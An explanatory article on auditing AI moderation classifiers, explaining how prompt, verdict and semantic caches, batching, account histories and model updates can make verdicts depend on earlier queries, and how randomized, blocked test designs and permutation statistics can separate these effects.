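When a language model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and reuses them when it processes later tokens. A prefix cache stores these numbers for the start of a prompt, such as the forum's 5,000 tokens of rules, so the model has to process only the new comment.

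OpenAI's current documentation gives the example of a similar classifier, in which a model judges whether a finished conversation shows that the user was satisfied. The developer puts the grading rules first so that every request can reuse them. In one deployment that followed this approach, about 70% of input tokens came from the cache.

The match must be exact from the first token, so a changing timestamp at the top of the prompt would prevent all reuse. The table shows how long entries last and who shares them, according to OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching*.

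| Provider | How long an entry lasts | Who can share it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours for a higher fee | One organization within one region, which can divide the cache further |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes, renewed with each use, or one hour for a higher fee | One workspace within an organization, but the whole organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI |
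| Microsoft Azure | Usually 5 to 10 minutes after the last use and at most an hour, or up to 24 hours with extended retention | One Azure subscription |

These periods have grown. When OpenAI introduced the feature, it always removed an entry within an hour of its last use, so an auditor who waited an hour between two identical requests could be sure of a fresh computation. An hour's wait no longer guarantees this. On a vLLM server, an entry's lifetime depends on traffic. A reply in the forum thread *Prefix Cache control* explains that the software discards the least recently used entries when it needs space.

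One of two identical requests can also hit the cache while the other misses. OpenAI keeps cache entries on individual machines, and when traffic exceeds about 15 requests a minute, it may send some requests to a machine that doesn't have the entry.

### Does a prefix hit change the answer?

In exact arithmetic, reusing the stored keys and values for the rules would not change a verdict. In these models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so those for the rules are the same whichever comment follows. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues from this that a model that reuses a stored opening will write exactly the same tokens as one that starts from scratch. The argument assumes that the model always picks the most probable token, and that its kernels are deterministic and give a token the same result however many tokens they process at once. Standard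 kernels often don't meet that last condition.

Providers tend to leave out these conditions. Anthropic says the response is "identical to what you would get if prompt caching were not used". According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the technique "won't change model outputs". OpenAI says only that caching doesn't change how the model generates its answer, not that identical requests will get identical answers.

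*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers sent one request at a time, so other requests could not interfere, and had the model always choose the most probable token. With the prefix cache off, repeated runs matched on all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities. They then compared answers to school mathematics problems with and without a cache hit.

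| Weights | Answers whose text changed | Answers that became right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | None |
| Compressed to 3, 4 or 8 bits | 41.5–48% | 20 of 1,100 (1.8%) |

Of the 20 answers whose correctness changed, 13 were right only with the cache and seven only without it. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so there is no good evidence that the cache made the models better or worse. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, also treats changed text and changed results as separate questions. An earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu did find a systematic effect on accuracy. *Same Request, Different Answer* says that differences in models and test items may explain the disagreement, and notes that the earlier study didn't check whether each method reproduced its own answers.

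The likely cause is the rounding that also makes answers depend on batch size. In the forum's case, the model processes 5,029 tokens in one pass without the cache and 29 with it, so the software may add the same numbers in a different order. With compressed weights, the software in these tests also rounded intermediate values to 8 bits, so a tiny difference could make a value round differently.

The researchers tested whether the compressed weights caused the extra changes by expanding the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and running them on the 16-bit kernels. Across 80 tasks in which a model called software tools over about ten requests, the share in which caching changed some output fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, close to the 37.5% for the original 16-bit model. Most of the extra changes therefore came from the arithmetic, and the loss of detail in the weights contributed little.

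As with batching, caching should change a one-word verdict far less often than a long mathematical answer. The changes were concentrated among tokens with a small lead over the runner-up. In the 4-bit model, caching changed 14 of 33 tokens with a lead between 0.03 and 0.1 logits, but none of the 8,038 tokens with a lead above 3 logits. With two candidates, a lead of 3 logits corresponds to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. None of these studies measured moderation verdicts directly.

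The numbers that the prefix cache stores for the rules are the same whether the previous comment was a threat or a greeting. The effect depends on whether any request with those rules arrived recently. An auditor who compares verdicts after violating and harmless comments would therefore miss it, since both kinds of comment leave the same entry in the cache.

The open-source program llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations, and it reuses the one whose opening overlaps most with the new request. Researchers ran the same 80 tasks twice in a row with prefix reuse on. One task differed between the runs when the second cache was off, and 31 differed when it was on, which is the default. The variation disappeared when they restored the caches to a known state before each request or task, so it was a fixed response to earlier requests rather than randomness.

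### Verdict caches

If an input's hash matches that of an earlier input, a verdict cache returns the stored verdict without running the model. An operator can share one cache among all users, as a platform might do for common phrases, and can set any expiry time or discard old entries when the cache is full.

If a classifier always gave the same verdict on the same text, caching its verdicts would change only the speed. But suppose it flags a certain slogan with probability 0.3 each time it computes a verdict, and 1,000 users post the slogan. If the classifier judges each post afresh, it will flag about 300 of them. With a cache shared across users, it reuses the first verdict for every post, as long as the cache entry lasts. The expected number of flags is still 300, but there is a 30% chance that every post is flagged and a 70% chance that none is.

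The cache also hides the noise from an auditor. If she sends the slogan twice within a minute, the second verdict is a copy of the first, so the two never differ. Two fresh computations would differ with probability

2 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42.

Say she tests 100 such items. She sends each one twice in quick succession, finds no differences, and records a repeat noise of zero. The next day, after the entries have expired, she sends all 100 in a new order, and about 42 verdicts differ from the day before. She concludes that order changes 42% of verdicts, although the classifier ignores order. About as many verdicts would have changed in the original order, because the differences came from the classifier computing the verdicts again.

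She can make the same mistake without waiting a day if she tests shared prompts. The software may cache verdicts for the whole prompt, so resending the same 25 comments in the same order returns the saved verdicts, while shuffling them creates a new prompt that needs fresh ones. She would then be comparing saved verdicts with fresh ones and attribute the difference to the shuffle.

The carry-over test is safer here because it measures the direction of the changes, and noise alone should switch about 21 verdicts in each direction between flag and pass.

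Whether the cache returns the right verdict depends largely on what the software includes in the hash. NVIDIA's Triton includes the model's version, so a new version doesn't reuse the old one's verdicts. If an operator leaves the version out, the cache can keep returning the old model's verdicts after an upgrade. A worse error can occur when the classifier reads the conversation but the hash covers only the latest message. "Do it tonight" might pass in a conversation about laundry, and the cache would then return that verdict when someone writes the same words in a conversation about arson.

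### Semantic caches

A semantic cache reuses an earlier answer even when the new query is worded differently. It converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier queries. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the cache returns the earlier answer. *MemBoost* (2026) explains that this creates false hits, which return an answer to a different question, and false misses, which call the model when an earlier answer could have been reused.

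A false hit can make a classifier return the wrong verdict. For example, "I'm going to kill you on Saturday" is a threat, while "I'm going to kill it on Saturday" is a performer's boast. If the two posts have a similarity of 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90, the model classifies whichever arrives first, and the cache reuses that verdict for the other.

| Arrangement | Threat | Boast |
|---|---|---|
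| No cache, either order | flag | pass |
| Cache, threat first | flag | flag, copied |
| Cache, boast first | pass, copied | pass |

The auditor learns little from testing the two posts in only one order. If both are flagged, the classifier may simply be strict about the word "kill". If both pass when she swaps the order, strictness can't explain the difference. She must start each run without stored answers, because an answer stored during the first run would otherwise determine the result of the second.

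Using many different pairs and sending each only once is easier. Suppose she prepares ten pairs, randomly picks five in which the threat goes first, and finds that both posts get a flag in those five and both pass in the other five. Only one of the 252 ways to choose five pairs out of ten matches the flags perfectly, so the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The total number of flags would be ten with or without the cache.

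The rate of such false hits depends on the similarity threshold and the material. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on pairs of questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits returned an answer that didn't fit the new question. A stricter setup, in which a second model checked the matches, cut this to 3% but found only about a fifth of the valid matches.

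Queries that share a template are harder for a cache to tell apart. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on 10,000 synthetic prompts with the same structure and different details. Every hit from GPTCache was wrong, and a cache that required an exact match had no hits. The threat and the boast also share a template, and the one word that differs between them decides the verdict. None of these tests used moderation decisions, so their error rates can't be used as estimates for a content classifier.

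*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes several newer designs meant to limit the errors. vCache lets the operator set a maximum error rate and learns separately for each entry when to reuse it. FreshCache instead limits the risk that a stored answer is out of date. Setting one threshold from early traffic is less reliable, because the error rate can exceed the limit when the traffic changes.

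Even a cache that stays within its error limit can give wrong verdicts on some kinds of posts too often. With 100,000 hits and a 1% limit, up to 1,000 answers may be wrong, and because the limit is an average, they could all fall on pairs like the threat and the boast. An operator could reduce the damage by giving each user a separate cache, so that one person's post can't affect the verdict on a stranger's, but this would also save less work.

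### Detecting a cache by timing

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed how an outsider can detect a cache without the provider's help. The concern was privacy, because if customers share a prefix cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Their audit compares the response times of two procedures.

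1. To produce a miss, an account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which counts as one token. The chance that the cache already holds a noticeable part of it is negligible.
2. To try to produce a hit, one account sends a random prompt between one and 25 times. A second account then sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. Only the second account's response time counts.
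3. The auditors collect 250 timings from each procedure, in random order. They limit each answer to one token, so that the timing reflects how long the model takes to read the prompt.
4. They apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

Let *F*_hit(*t*) be the share of timings from the hit procedure that are no longer than *t*, and *F*_miss(*t*) the same share for the miss procedure. Since hits should be faster, the statistic is the largest value of

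*D* = *F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*)

over all times *t*. If 80% of the hit timings and 30% of the miss timings are below 0.3 seconds, *D* is at least 0.5. For samples of this size, the one-sided p-value is roughly exp(−2*D*²*nm*/(*n* + *m*)), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of timings. With 250 in each group this becomes exp(−250*D*²), so a *D* of 0.28 already gives a p-value of about 3 in a billion.

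Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, and set a stricter limit when they ran several versions of a test on the same service. Estimating a p-value that small by shuffling would take about 100 million shuffles, whereas the formula needs none. Even with 25 preliminary requests for each hit, the test cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models they audited.

Audits run in September and early October 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. The tests first repeated prompts from one account, then changed the prompts' endings, and finally used accounts belonging to different customers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven providers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing involved an embedding model. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the audits found sharing only within an organization,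 which matched what the two companies had published.

These results are out of date. Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding cache before the paper came out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft now say that different customers don't share prompt caches.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek's replies reported how many tokens came from its cache, so Gu and colleagues knew they had produced cache hits, yet they found no significant difference in timing. In follow-up tests on three services, they could distinguish hits from misses fairly reliably with prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but their accuracy fell towards guessing as the prompts got shorter.

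This makes the method difficult to apply to a moderation service that begins every request with its own fixed rules. The auditor controls only the comment, which may be 29 tokens long, so she may be unable to produce a cache miss for comparison. A verdict cache should be easier to find, because a hit skips the model. Gu and colleagues didn't test one, but they expected others could adapt their audit to other types of cache.

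Sometimes an auditor can detect caching without timings, because OpenAI and Anthropic report the number of cached tokens with each response. But a missing number doesn't prove that there was no cache. In the tests for *Same Request, Different Answer*, one version of vLLM left the field empty while its log recorded hits on up to 99% of cache lookups.

A difference in response time shows that a cache exists, but not that it changes verdicts, because a service could answer faster after a cache hit and still return the same verdict on every item. To show an effect on verdicts, the auditor has to assign hits and misses at random and compare the verdicts.

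Gu and colleagues found that when OpenAI's embedding model answered a repeated prompt unusually fast, the numbers it returned usually differed from those in slower replies by about 0.0001 to 0.00001 each. They suggested that the provider might store cached values with fewer digits, but could not confirm this. This is rare direct evidence that a cache hit can alter the output of a commercial service. The finding concerns embeddings in 2024, and a classifier built on them would change its verdict only for items very close to the threshold.

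### Conversations and account histories

Many services also use earlier queries deliberately, because a message on its own can be misleading.

In the simplest case, the earlier queries are part of the same conversation. "How long does it take to work?" is an ordinary question after one about headache tablets but an alarming one after a question about poisoning a neighbour's dog. A classifier that reads the whole conversation should judge the two differently. The item in OpenAI's satisfaction example is also a complete conversation. In such cases it makes sense to count the whole conversation as the input, so a different verdict after different messages does not violate separability.

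An auditor may submit a conversation without noticing. With OpenAI's Responses API, a developer can send a new message with the identifier of the previous response, and the earlier messages remain part of the history. Two requests with the same new message can therefore give the model quite different inputs.

Account-level risk signals cover a longer period. Anthropic suggests human review for some users, and Roblox imposes rising penalties. In both cases, the account's history affects what happens to the user. A service could also use that history in the verdict itself, for example by lowering the flagging threshold for accounts with recent violations.

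Suppose an account's threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.40 after three flags and stays there for a week. A borderline post that scores 0.45 would pass on a new account but be flagged on one with three flags. The carry-over test with forty posts would hardly detect this, because the account would soon reach three flags and the classifier would then flag the borderline posts in both conditions.

To test whether earlier posts change later verdicts, an auditor has to assign histories to whole accounts. Suppose she uses eight accounts. She sends three violating posts from each of four randomly chosen accounts and three harmless posts from each of the others, then sends the same borderline post from all eight. If that post is flagged on all four accounts with violations and on none of the others, the one-sided p-value is 1/70. She doesn't need to know which part of the service uses the history to make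 this comparison.

A related reason for keeping histories is that some messages are harmful only as a sequence. If someone sends a stranger "Are you home?" fifty times in one evening, no single message breaks a rule, but together they are harassment. A classifier that is separable with respect to earlier queries could not treat the fiftieth message differently from the first. To stop this behaviour, an operator has to consider earlier messages, either in the verdict or in a later decision about the account.

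### Defences that watch for patterns

Operators may also look for sequences of queries that suggest an attack on the classifier. An attacker can send many slight variations of one text to learn where the threshold lies, and each query may look harmless on its own. One defence compares an account's new queries with its recent ones. If it finds unusually many close matches, the service can refuse further requests, slow them down or ask a person to review the account.

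This dependence is also intended, because a defence that examined each query alone could not recognise the pattern. Operators have reason not to publish the details, which could help the people they are trying to stop. An outsider may therefore be able to show that earlier queries affect later verdicts without learning which rule is responsible. Showing this does not settle whether the dependence is a fault.

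An audit can trigger these defences by accident, because repeated borderline posts, small changes in wording and many violating texts from one account resemble the behaviour the operator is looking for. If the service becomes stricter after the 200th query, the remaining verdicts show how it treats a suspicious account, which ordinary users may never experience.

Randomizing the order can't make these later verdicts representative of normal use. Plotting the flag rate and number of refusals over the course of the audit would help the auditor notice a lasting change. If the operator knows about the audit, it can exempt her account from the defence. She would then learn more about the classifier itself and less about the service the public uses.

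## How can order, neighbours, caching and time be told apart?

When an auditor sends the same comments twice and some verdicts change, the cause may be the order of the comments, their neighbours, a cache, the account's history or a change in the service between runs. She can narrow down the cause by sending the comments under several conditions that differ as little as possible and comparing how often verdicts change under each.

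### The steps of an audit

1. She fixes the request: the exact prompt, the settings, the threshold and, if the provider offers one, a dated version of the model. A general name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next week.
2. She chooses the items. Most are borderline comments, which flip most easily. A few are so clear that their verdicts should never change, so a flip among them is a warning that the service itself may have changed.
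3. She runs a pilot with items she won't use again. It measures repeat noise, shows how long earlier queries affect later verdicts, and helps her look for caches and choose a statistic.
4. She picks conditions from the table below and decides which flip rates to compare for each question.
5. She divides the items into blocks and draws the order of the conditions at random within each block.
6. She publishes the analysis plan.
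7. She runs the audit. With each verdict she records the time, the account, the full prompt, the score, the response time, and any error message, model name or token count that the service returns.
8. She analyses the data as planned and reports every condition she ran, including those that made no difference.

### Eight conditions and what they separate

In the table, the auditor first sends every comment in a shared-prompt batch of 25. She then sends the comments again under some of these conditions and counts the verdicts that differ from the first run. For the added-load condition, she instead compares against the verdicts on comments sent alone.

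| Condition | What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate repeat | The moment and the other traffic | Prompt, account, hour | Any flips are repeat noise. No flips could mean a stable classifier or a verdict cache |
| Delayed repeat | Hour, load, contents of the caches, account history | Prompt, account | More flips than in immediate repeats: an expired cache entry, a model update, load or history |
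| Same batch reordered | Slots and the order of the neighbours | Which comments share the prompt | More flips than in delayed repeats: slot or order |
| Same slot, new neighbours | The other 24 comments, and therefore their order | Slot, batch size | More flips than in delayed repeats: the neighbours or their order |
| New random batch | Slot, neighbours and order | Batch size, rules | More flips than in reordered batches: which neighbours are present |
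| Item alone | No neighbours, a shorter prompt, perhaps another answer format | Item, rules, account | More flips than in delayed repeats: the shared prompt or the new format |
| Item alone under auditor-made load | Number of requests in progress | Prompt, account | More flips than when she resends the item alone without the load: the server batch, or a fallback at busy times |
| New account | History, and any cache that accounts don't share | Prompt, hour | More flips than in repeats sent from the old account at the same time: history or an account-level cache |

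The delayed repeat is the baseline for most of the other conditions, because they also take place some time after the first run. If the auditor compared reordered batches with immediate repeats instead, she would count the effect of the delay as an effect of order.

The conditions that change the order, slot or neighbours come from Xie and Alanwar, who separated those three influences in models they ran themselves. An outsider can copy these conditions if she writes the shared prompt. If the service instead takes a list of comments and builds its own prompts, she can arrange the list in the same ways. A flip would then show that the list's arrangement matters, but seeing no flips might only mean that the service judges each comment separately.

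### What an outsider can arrange

An auditor controls the text she sends, its order, the time between requests and the account she uses. She usually can't choose the machine that answers. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues sent all their queries to one fixed server address, because different data centres could return different results. A customer of a moderation service may be able to choose a region, which gives her only part of that control.

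She also can't choose the other requests in her server batch. Sending 30 requests at the same moment doesn't prove that the server computed them together, since it may spread them over several machines or finish some before others begin. Kadadekar could seldom confirm that requests had run together, even with his own serving software. In another part of his work, he found that requests sent at the same moment gave the same results as requests explicitly put in one batch 99.4% of the time. But fewer than 1% of the safety labels flipped under either method, so the two would have agreed on nearly everything anyway.

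Adding load therefore works best on small services. Fifty extra requests might fill a batch on a lightly used server, but they would increase one second of peak traffic on the Roblox filter by only about one part in 7,000. An auditor who sees no effect on a service that size has learned very little about batching. The extra requests should come from a second account, so they don't alter the first account's history, and should stay within the provider's rate limits.

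### Time of day and model updates

If an auditor sends the original batches on Monday morning and the reordered ones on Saturday night, any difference between weekday and weekend service would look like an effect of order.

Such differences can occur even when the model's version is fixed. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and averaged each group of ten. The scores showed no long-term trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in these averages. The combined effect of the cycles had a range of 0.14 from its highest point to its lowest. The daily pattern also differed between days of the week, so an auditor couldn't correct for it by always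 testing at the same time of day.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computation at busy times, for instance by sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model. This is a guess, because they could not see OpenAI's servers, and they tested only one problem on one model. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), by contrast, reports that GPT-4.1's average results on the same data-analysis task were fairly stable across five days, including a weekend, although replies came faster at the weekend. Five days are too few to rule out a weekly cycle, and neither study measured moderation verdicts. The size of the problem for a classifier is therefore unknown, but the precaution takes little effort.

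As a precaution against model updates, the auditor interleaves the conditions. After the original run and a planned delay, the auditor sends an exact copy of each batch, a reordered version and a new random batch, all within one short period and in random order. If the provider updated the model during the delay, the update affects all three. If the update comes in the middle of the period, the random order determines which versions it affects.

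*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) used this approach, which statisticians call blocking, to study Google's advertisements. The researchers could run only ten simulated browsers at a time, and the advertisements changed from hour to hour. They therefore ran many blocks of ten in sequence and gave the treatment to five randomly chosen browsers in each block. Their permutation test exchanged labels only between browsers in the same block. There are 252 ways to choose five browsers from ten in one block, and 252², or 63,504, ways across two blocks. Adding blocks therefore made small p-values possible without comparing browsers that had run at different times.

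In a classifier audit, 1,000 comments could form ten blocks of 100, each with four batches of 25. To test whether reordering matters, the auditor counts the flips in the exact copy and the reordered version of each batch. She then shuffles by swapping the labels "exact copy" and "reordered" within randomly chosen pairs. To test new random batches, she deals the 100 comments in each block into four new groups. Comments can then move between batches but not between blocks, so she swaps the labels for whole blocks.

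Testing for an effect of neighbours is harder when order also matters. The label swap assumes that the two versions would have given the same verdicts, which is false if reordering alone changes some of them. It is then better to estimate how many more verdicts flip in new batches than in reordered ones, and to resample whole blocks to get a confidence interval for that difference.

### Waiting periods and separate accounts

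The effect of an earlier query may last minutes or weeks, so the auditor has to measure how long it lasts before choosing a waiting period. Hannák and colleagues found that searching Google for "hawaii" changed the results of a search for "urban outfitters" made directly afterwards. A user in Boston saw the clothing chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the local ones.

Hannák and colleagues used two browsers to measure how long an earlier search affected the results of a later one. One browser searched for a first term, waited, and then searched for a second, while the other searched only for the second. They repeated this with different waits and 50 pairs of terms. With waits under ten minutes, the two browsers shared on average seven of their ten results. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. They found no such effect on Bing or DuckDuckGo,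 so a waiting period that suits one service may be unnecessary on another.

*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) describes a repeat of this check before a study of news results. A search for "best pizza places" in Cambridge gave the same results in a normal browser window and a private one. After someone searched for train tickets to Manchester in the normal window, a result about Manchester appeared among the pizza places in both windows. Ten minutes later it was gone. The private window did not isolate the test, perhaps because both windows used the same computer and internet connection.

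That study ran too many queries to wait ten minutes between them. It used Google's news tab instead, where two such checks found no effect. Two checks are weak evidence that an effect is negligible, so the 50 pairs Hannák and colleagues tried are a better model for a pilot.

If an auditor waits 11 minutes between queries, sending 1,000 queries from one account takes more than a week. Ten accounts in parallel would take about 18 hours, but the auditor would then have to check that the accounts themselves don't differ. Hannák and colleagues did this by including two identical accounts in every experiment. The accounts sent the same searches at the same time from neighbouring internet addresses, and the differences between the identical pair's results showed how much noise to expect when judging the other accounts.

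If a violation stays on an account's record for months, the auditor can't practically wait for its effect to pass. Unless she is testing account histories, she can keep violating posts off her accounts or give every account the same mix of violating and acceptable posts. The service could still link separate accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or an organization. Some providers also forbid users from holding several accounts.

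### Avoiding caches without adding a new difference

A verdict cache can hide noise between repeats of the same prompt. The simplest remedy is to wait until the stored verdicts expire before repeating it. If the auditor doesn't know when that happens, she can make each prompt unique with a small edit, such as adding a random number on its own line.

Putting the number in the first line prevents hits in both a prefix cache and a verdict cache, while putting it in the last line prevents hits only in the verdict cache. The auditor can try both positions to look for the effects of each cache separately. Neither edit is likely to prevent hits in a semantic cache, so she would need to wait for its entries to expire or use each item only once. If the service adds its own rules before her comment, she can't change the opening of the model's input.

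A number in the prompt may itself change verdicts, as relabeling the items did in the shared-prompt experiments, so every version of a batch, including the original and the exact copy, should get a fresh random number. If 3% of verdicts flip when only the number changes and 8% flip when both the number and the order change, the auditor can attribute about 5 percentage points to order. If she had left the number out of the copies, she would have attributed its effect to order as well.

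To measure the edit's own effect, she can wait until all the stored entries have expired, then send two copies of a batch, one with its old number and one with a new number. She should choose at random which copy to send first.

### A changed model or changed instructions

If the labels on clear-cut items start to flip halfway through an audit, the provider may have replaced the model, or kept it and changed the hidden instructions around it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *AgentProv* to check whether companies that sell access to a named model really serve it, and the test tries to tell these two cases apart.

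AgentProv compares two services by the tools their models choose, whereas most earlier tests compare the text the services write. In one of its templates, a user asks for a team meeting on Thursday, and the model can pick among four calendar tools with different names and identical descriptions. Since the tools do the same thing, the choice depends mainly on preferences the model acquired in training. Wang and colleagues randomize the tools' order for each request so that a tendency to choose the first tool doesn't distort the result.

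They send each of 20 templates 50 times to a trusted copy of the model and 50 times to the service under test. For template *k* and tool *a*, let *r*(*k*, *a*) be the share of requests in which the trusted copy chose that tool, and *s*(*k*, *a*) the share for the tested service. Apart from a constant factor, the statistic is

*T* = Σₖ Σₐ (*r*(*k*, *a*) − *s*(*k*, *a*))²

They then run a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles of the labels "trusted" and "tested". They shuffle labels only within each template, because a calendar request and an email request offer different tools. In a classifier audit, the auditor can likewise send each comment several times under two conditions and shuffle the condition labels only among the verdicts on that comment. Shuffling labels across comments would add noise, because a threat and a recipe would get different verdicts anyway.

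The AgentProv test assumes that the answers to one template are independent. A verdict cache would break this assumption, because 50 copies of one stored answer look like a strong preference. Randomising the tool order makes exact repeats less common but doesn't rule them out.

Wang and colleagues tested whether audits can tell a changed model from changed instructions. They took five small open models and changed only the hidden instructions, using a blank space, a short standard sentence or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Any report of a different model was therefore a false alarm. AgentProv raised one false alarm in 15 comparisons, while two tests based on written text raised ten and eight. One of the text tests raised a false alarm for the blank space in three of the five models. In another experiment, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, so its low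 false-alarm count wasn't merely due to insensitivity.

AgentProv tolerates some changes to instructions, but it raised false alarms for two of six models when the researchers added a longer set of instructions of the kind that software agents use.

A service's reported token count is a second clue. If the auditor counts 40 tokens in her request and the service reports 65, the service has probably added 25. Wang and colleagues checked nine models offered through a reseller and found unexplained extra tokens in five. AgentProv accepted four of those five as the claimed model, while the text test, which is more easily disturbed, rejected all five. These results fit the idea that hidden instructions caused false rejections in the text test, but nobody outside the companies knows which models were really running.

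An auditor who writes prompts for a general language model can use both methods. She can include a few tool-choice requests in every block and log the token counts. If verdicts shift and the token count jumps while the tool choices stay the same, changed instructions are the more likely explanation. If the tool choices shift too, a new model becomes more likely, though this doesn't prove it. Dedicated moderation endpoints don't offer a choice of tools, so she has only the clear-cut items, the reported model name and the provider's announcements. These can show that something changed, but often not what.

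### Publishing the plan

The auditor's plan should specify the conditions, the comparisons, the statistic, the number of shuffles and the result that would count as evidence of dependence. It should also specify how she will handle timeouts and model changes. If requests time out more often in one condition and she drops them, she may remove the verdicts that load affected. It is safer to count a timeout as a third outcome, alongside flag and pass. If the provider announces a new model during the run, she could, for example, discard the current block and restart it.

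The auditor can still revise the plan after the pilot, as long as she says so. Xie and Alanwar first required one of their procedures to reproduce 99.5% of the original verdicts. A small trial then showed that rounding could change the verdict in near-ties, so they added an exception for these before the full runs and reported the change. If they had added it after seeing the main results, readers would have had reason to suspect that they had loosened the requirement in order to pass.

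An auditor who has no particular pattern in mind can let a computer search for one, as long as the data it searches are separate from the data used for the test. The 2014 advertising study trained a program on some of its blocks to guess from the advertisements which treatment a browser had received, then used the program's accuracy on the remaining blocks as the test statistic. A classifier audit could do the same with verdicts, but it would have to set aside part of the data for training.

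An operator who reads the plan might recognise the audit and treat it differently. The auditor can publish the method and a hash of the full list of comments, but hold back the comments themselves. The hash reveals nothing useful about the comments in advance, and once she publishes them, anyone can use it to confirm that she didn't swap them. Wang and colleagues give a reason to keep some test items private. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one on 48 of their templates, and it passed as the larger model on those 48 but failed on 12 others left out of its training.

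### An invented audit

In an invented example, an auditor sends 1,000 borderline comments in batches of 25, immediately repeats the batches, and waits a day. She then sends exact copies, reordered versions and new random batches, interleaved within short periods.

| Condition | Verdicts that differ from the first run | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate repeat | 10 | 1% |
| Delayed repeat | 20 | 2% |
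| Same batch reordered | 70 | 7% |
| New random batch | 90 | 9% |

The immediate repeats suggest a repeat noise of about 1%. The extra percentage point after a day could come from a model update, a different load, the account's history or a cache. If the true noise is 2% and a cache answered half of the immediate repeats, only 1% would flip. The auditor could test for this by sending more immediate repeats with a new number in each prompt to avoid cached answers. A flip rate of 2% would support the cache explanation, provided that she has measured the effect of adding the number.

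Reordered batches flipped 5 points more often than delayed repeats. Both contain the same comments and were sent in the same periods, so unless caching explains the difference, it supports an effect of slot or order. To find out which of the two matters, she would have to keep some comments in their slots while reordering the rest.

New batches flipped another 2 points more often, which supports an effect of which comments share the prompt.

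If all 1,000 comments and all the conditions were independent, the 95% intervals for these differences would be roughly 3.2 to 6.8 points for reordering, −0.4 to 4.4 for new neighbours and −0.1 to 2.1 for the delay. Only the reordering interval clearly excludes zero. The true intervals could be wider, because comments in one batch tend to flip together, or narrower, because every condition used the same comments.

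Even with perfect measurements, the auditor couldn't simply split the 9% into 2 points for noise and delay, 5 for order and slot, and 2 for neighbours. A verdict has only two values, so a second disturbance can reverse a flip caused by the first. The two causes can also interact. The 2 points for neighbours don't measure the share of verdicts that would flip if she replaced the neighbours and kept the slot. That share would probably be larger, because new neighbours also bring a new order.

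Flip rates also distort the relative size of the causes. In the threshold model that Xie and Alanwar use, the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the variation that the context adds to the scores. If the classifier flags half of all items, a context that contributes a share *D* of the total variation in scores flips

arccos(1 − *D*)/π

of the verdicts. A share of 1% flips 4.5% of them, and a share of 10% flips 14.4%.

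For the invented audit, the formula gives shares of about 0.2% for delayed repeats, 2.4% for reordered batches and 4.0% for new batches. The neighbours account for 1.6 of the 4.0, or about 40% of the variation, although they added only 2 of the 9 points in the flip rate. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions that scores follow a bell curve and that the context affects every item equally strongly. The auditor should therefore report the four flip rates and treat any division among causes as an estimate.

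## How many queries are needed, and which items should be sent?

In the invented audit, 1,000 comments were enough to show that reordering a batch changed verdicts, but not enough to show that placing comments with new neighbours did. If the true flip rates are 9% for new batches and 7% for reordered ones, an audit of that size has about a 38% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need about 2,900 comments for an 80% chance.

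The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test with a fixed number of items would detect with that power. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, suggests calculating it before deciding whether the test is worth running.

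A measured effect smaller than the minimum detectable effect is usually inconclusive. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) studied models that edit program code. A change of wording had an apparent effect of 27.6 points on one model, but the minimum detectable effect for that model was 34.9 points, so the study could neither show nor rule out a 27.6-point effect.

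### Three sample sizes

Suppose an auditor sends each item once under each of two conditions and wants to see at least one flip. If the true flip rate is *p*, then *n* independent pairs all agree with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She wants this to be at most 5%, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

Kadadekar's hand-corrected estimate for server batches is *p* = 0.16%, which gives an *n* of about 1,870 pairs, or 3,740 requests. The calculation assumes that pairs flip independently, that verdicts never flip when nothing changes, and that the two requests in each pair met different conditions. An outsider can't ensure different conditions for server batches, and if only a fifth of the pairs met them, she would need about five times as many pairs.

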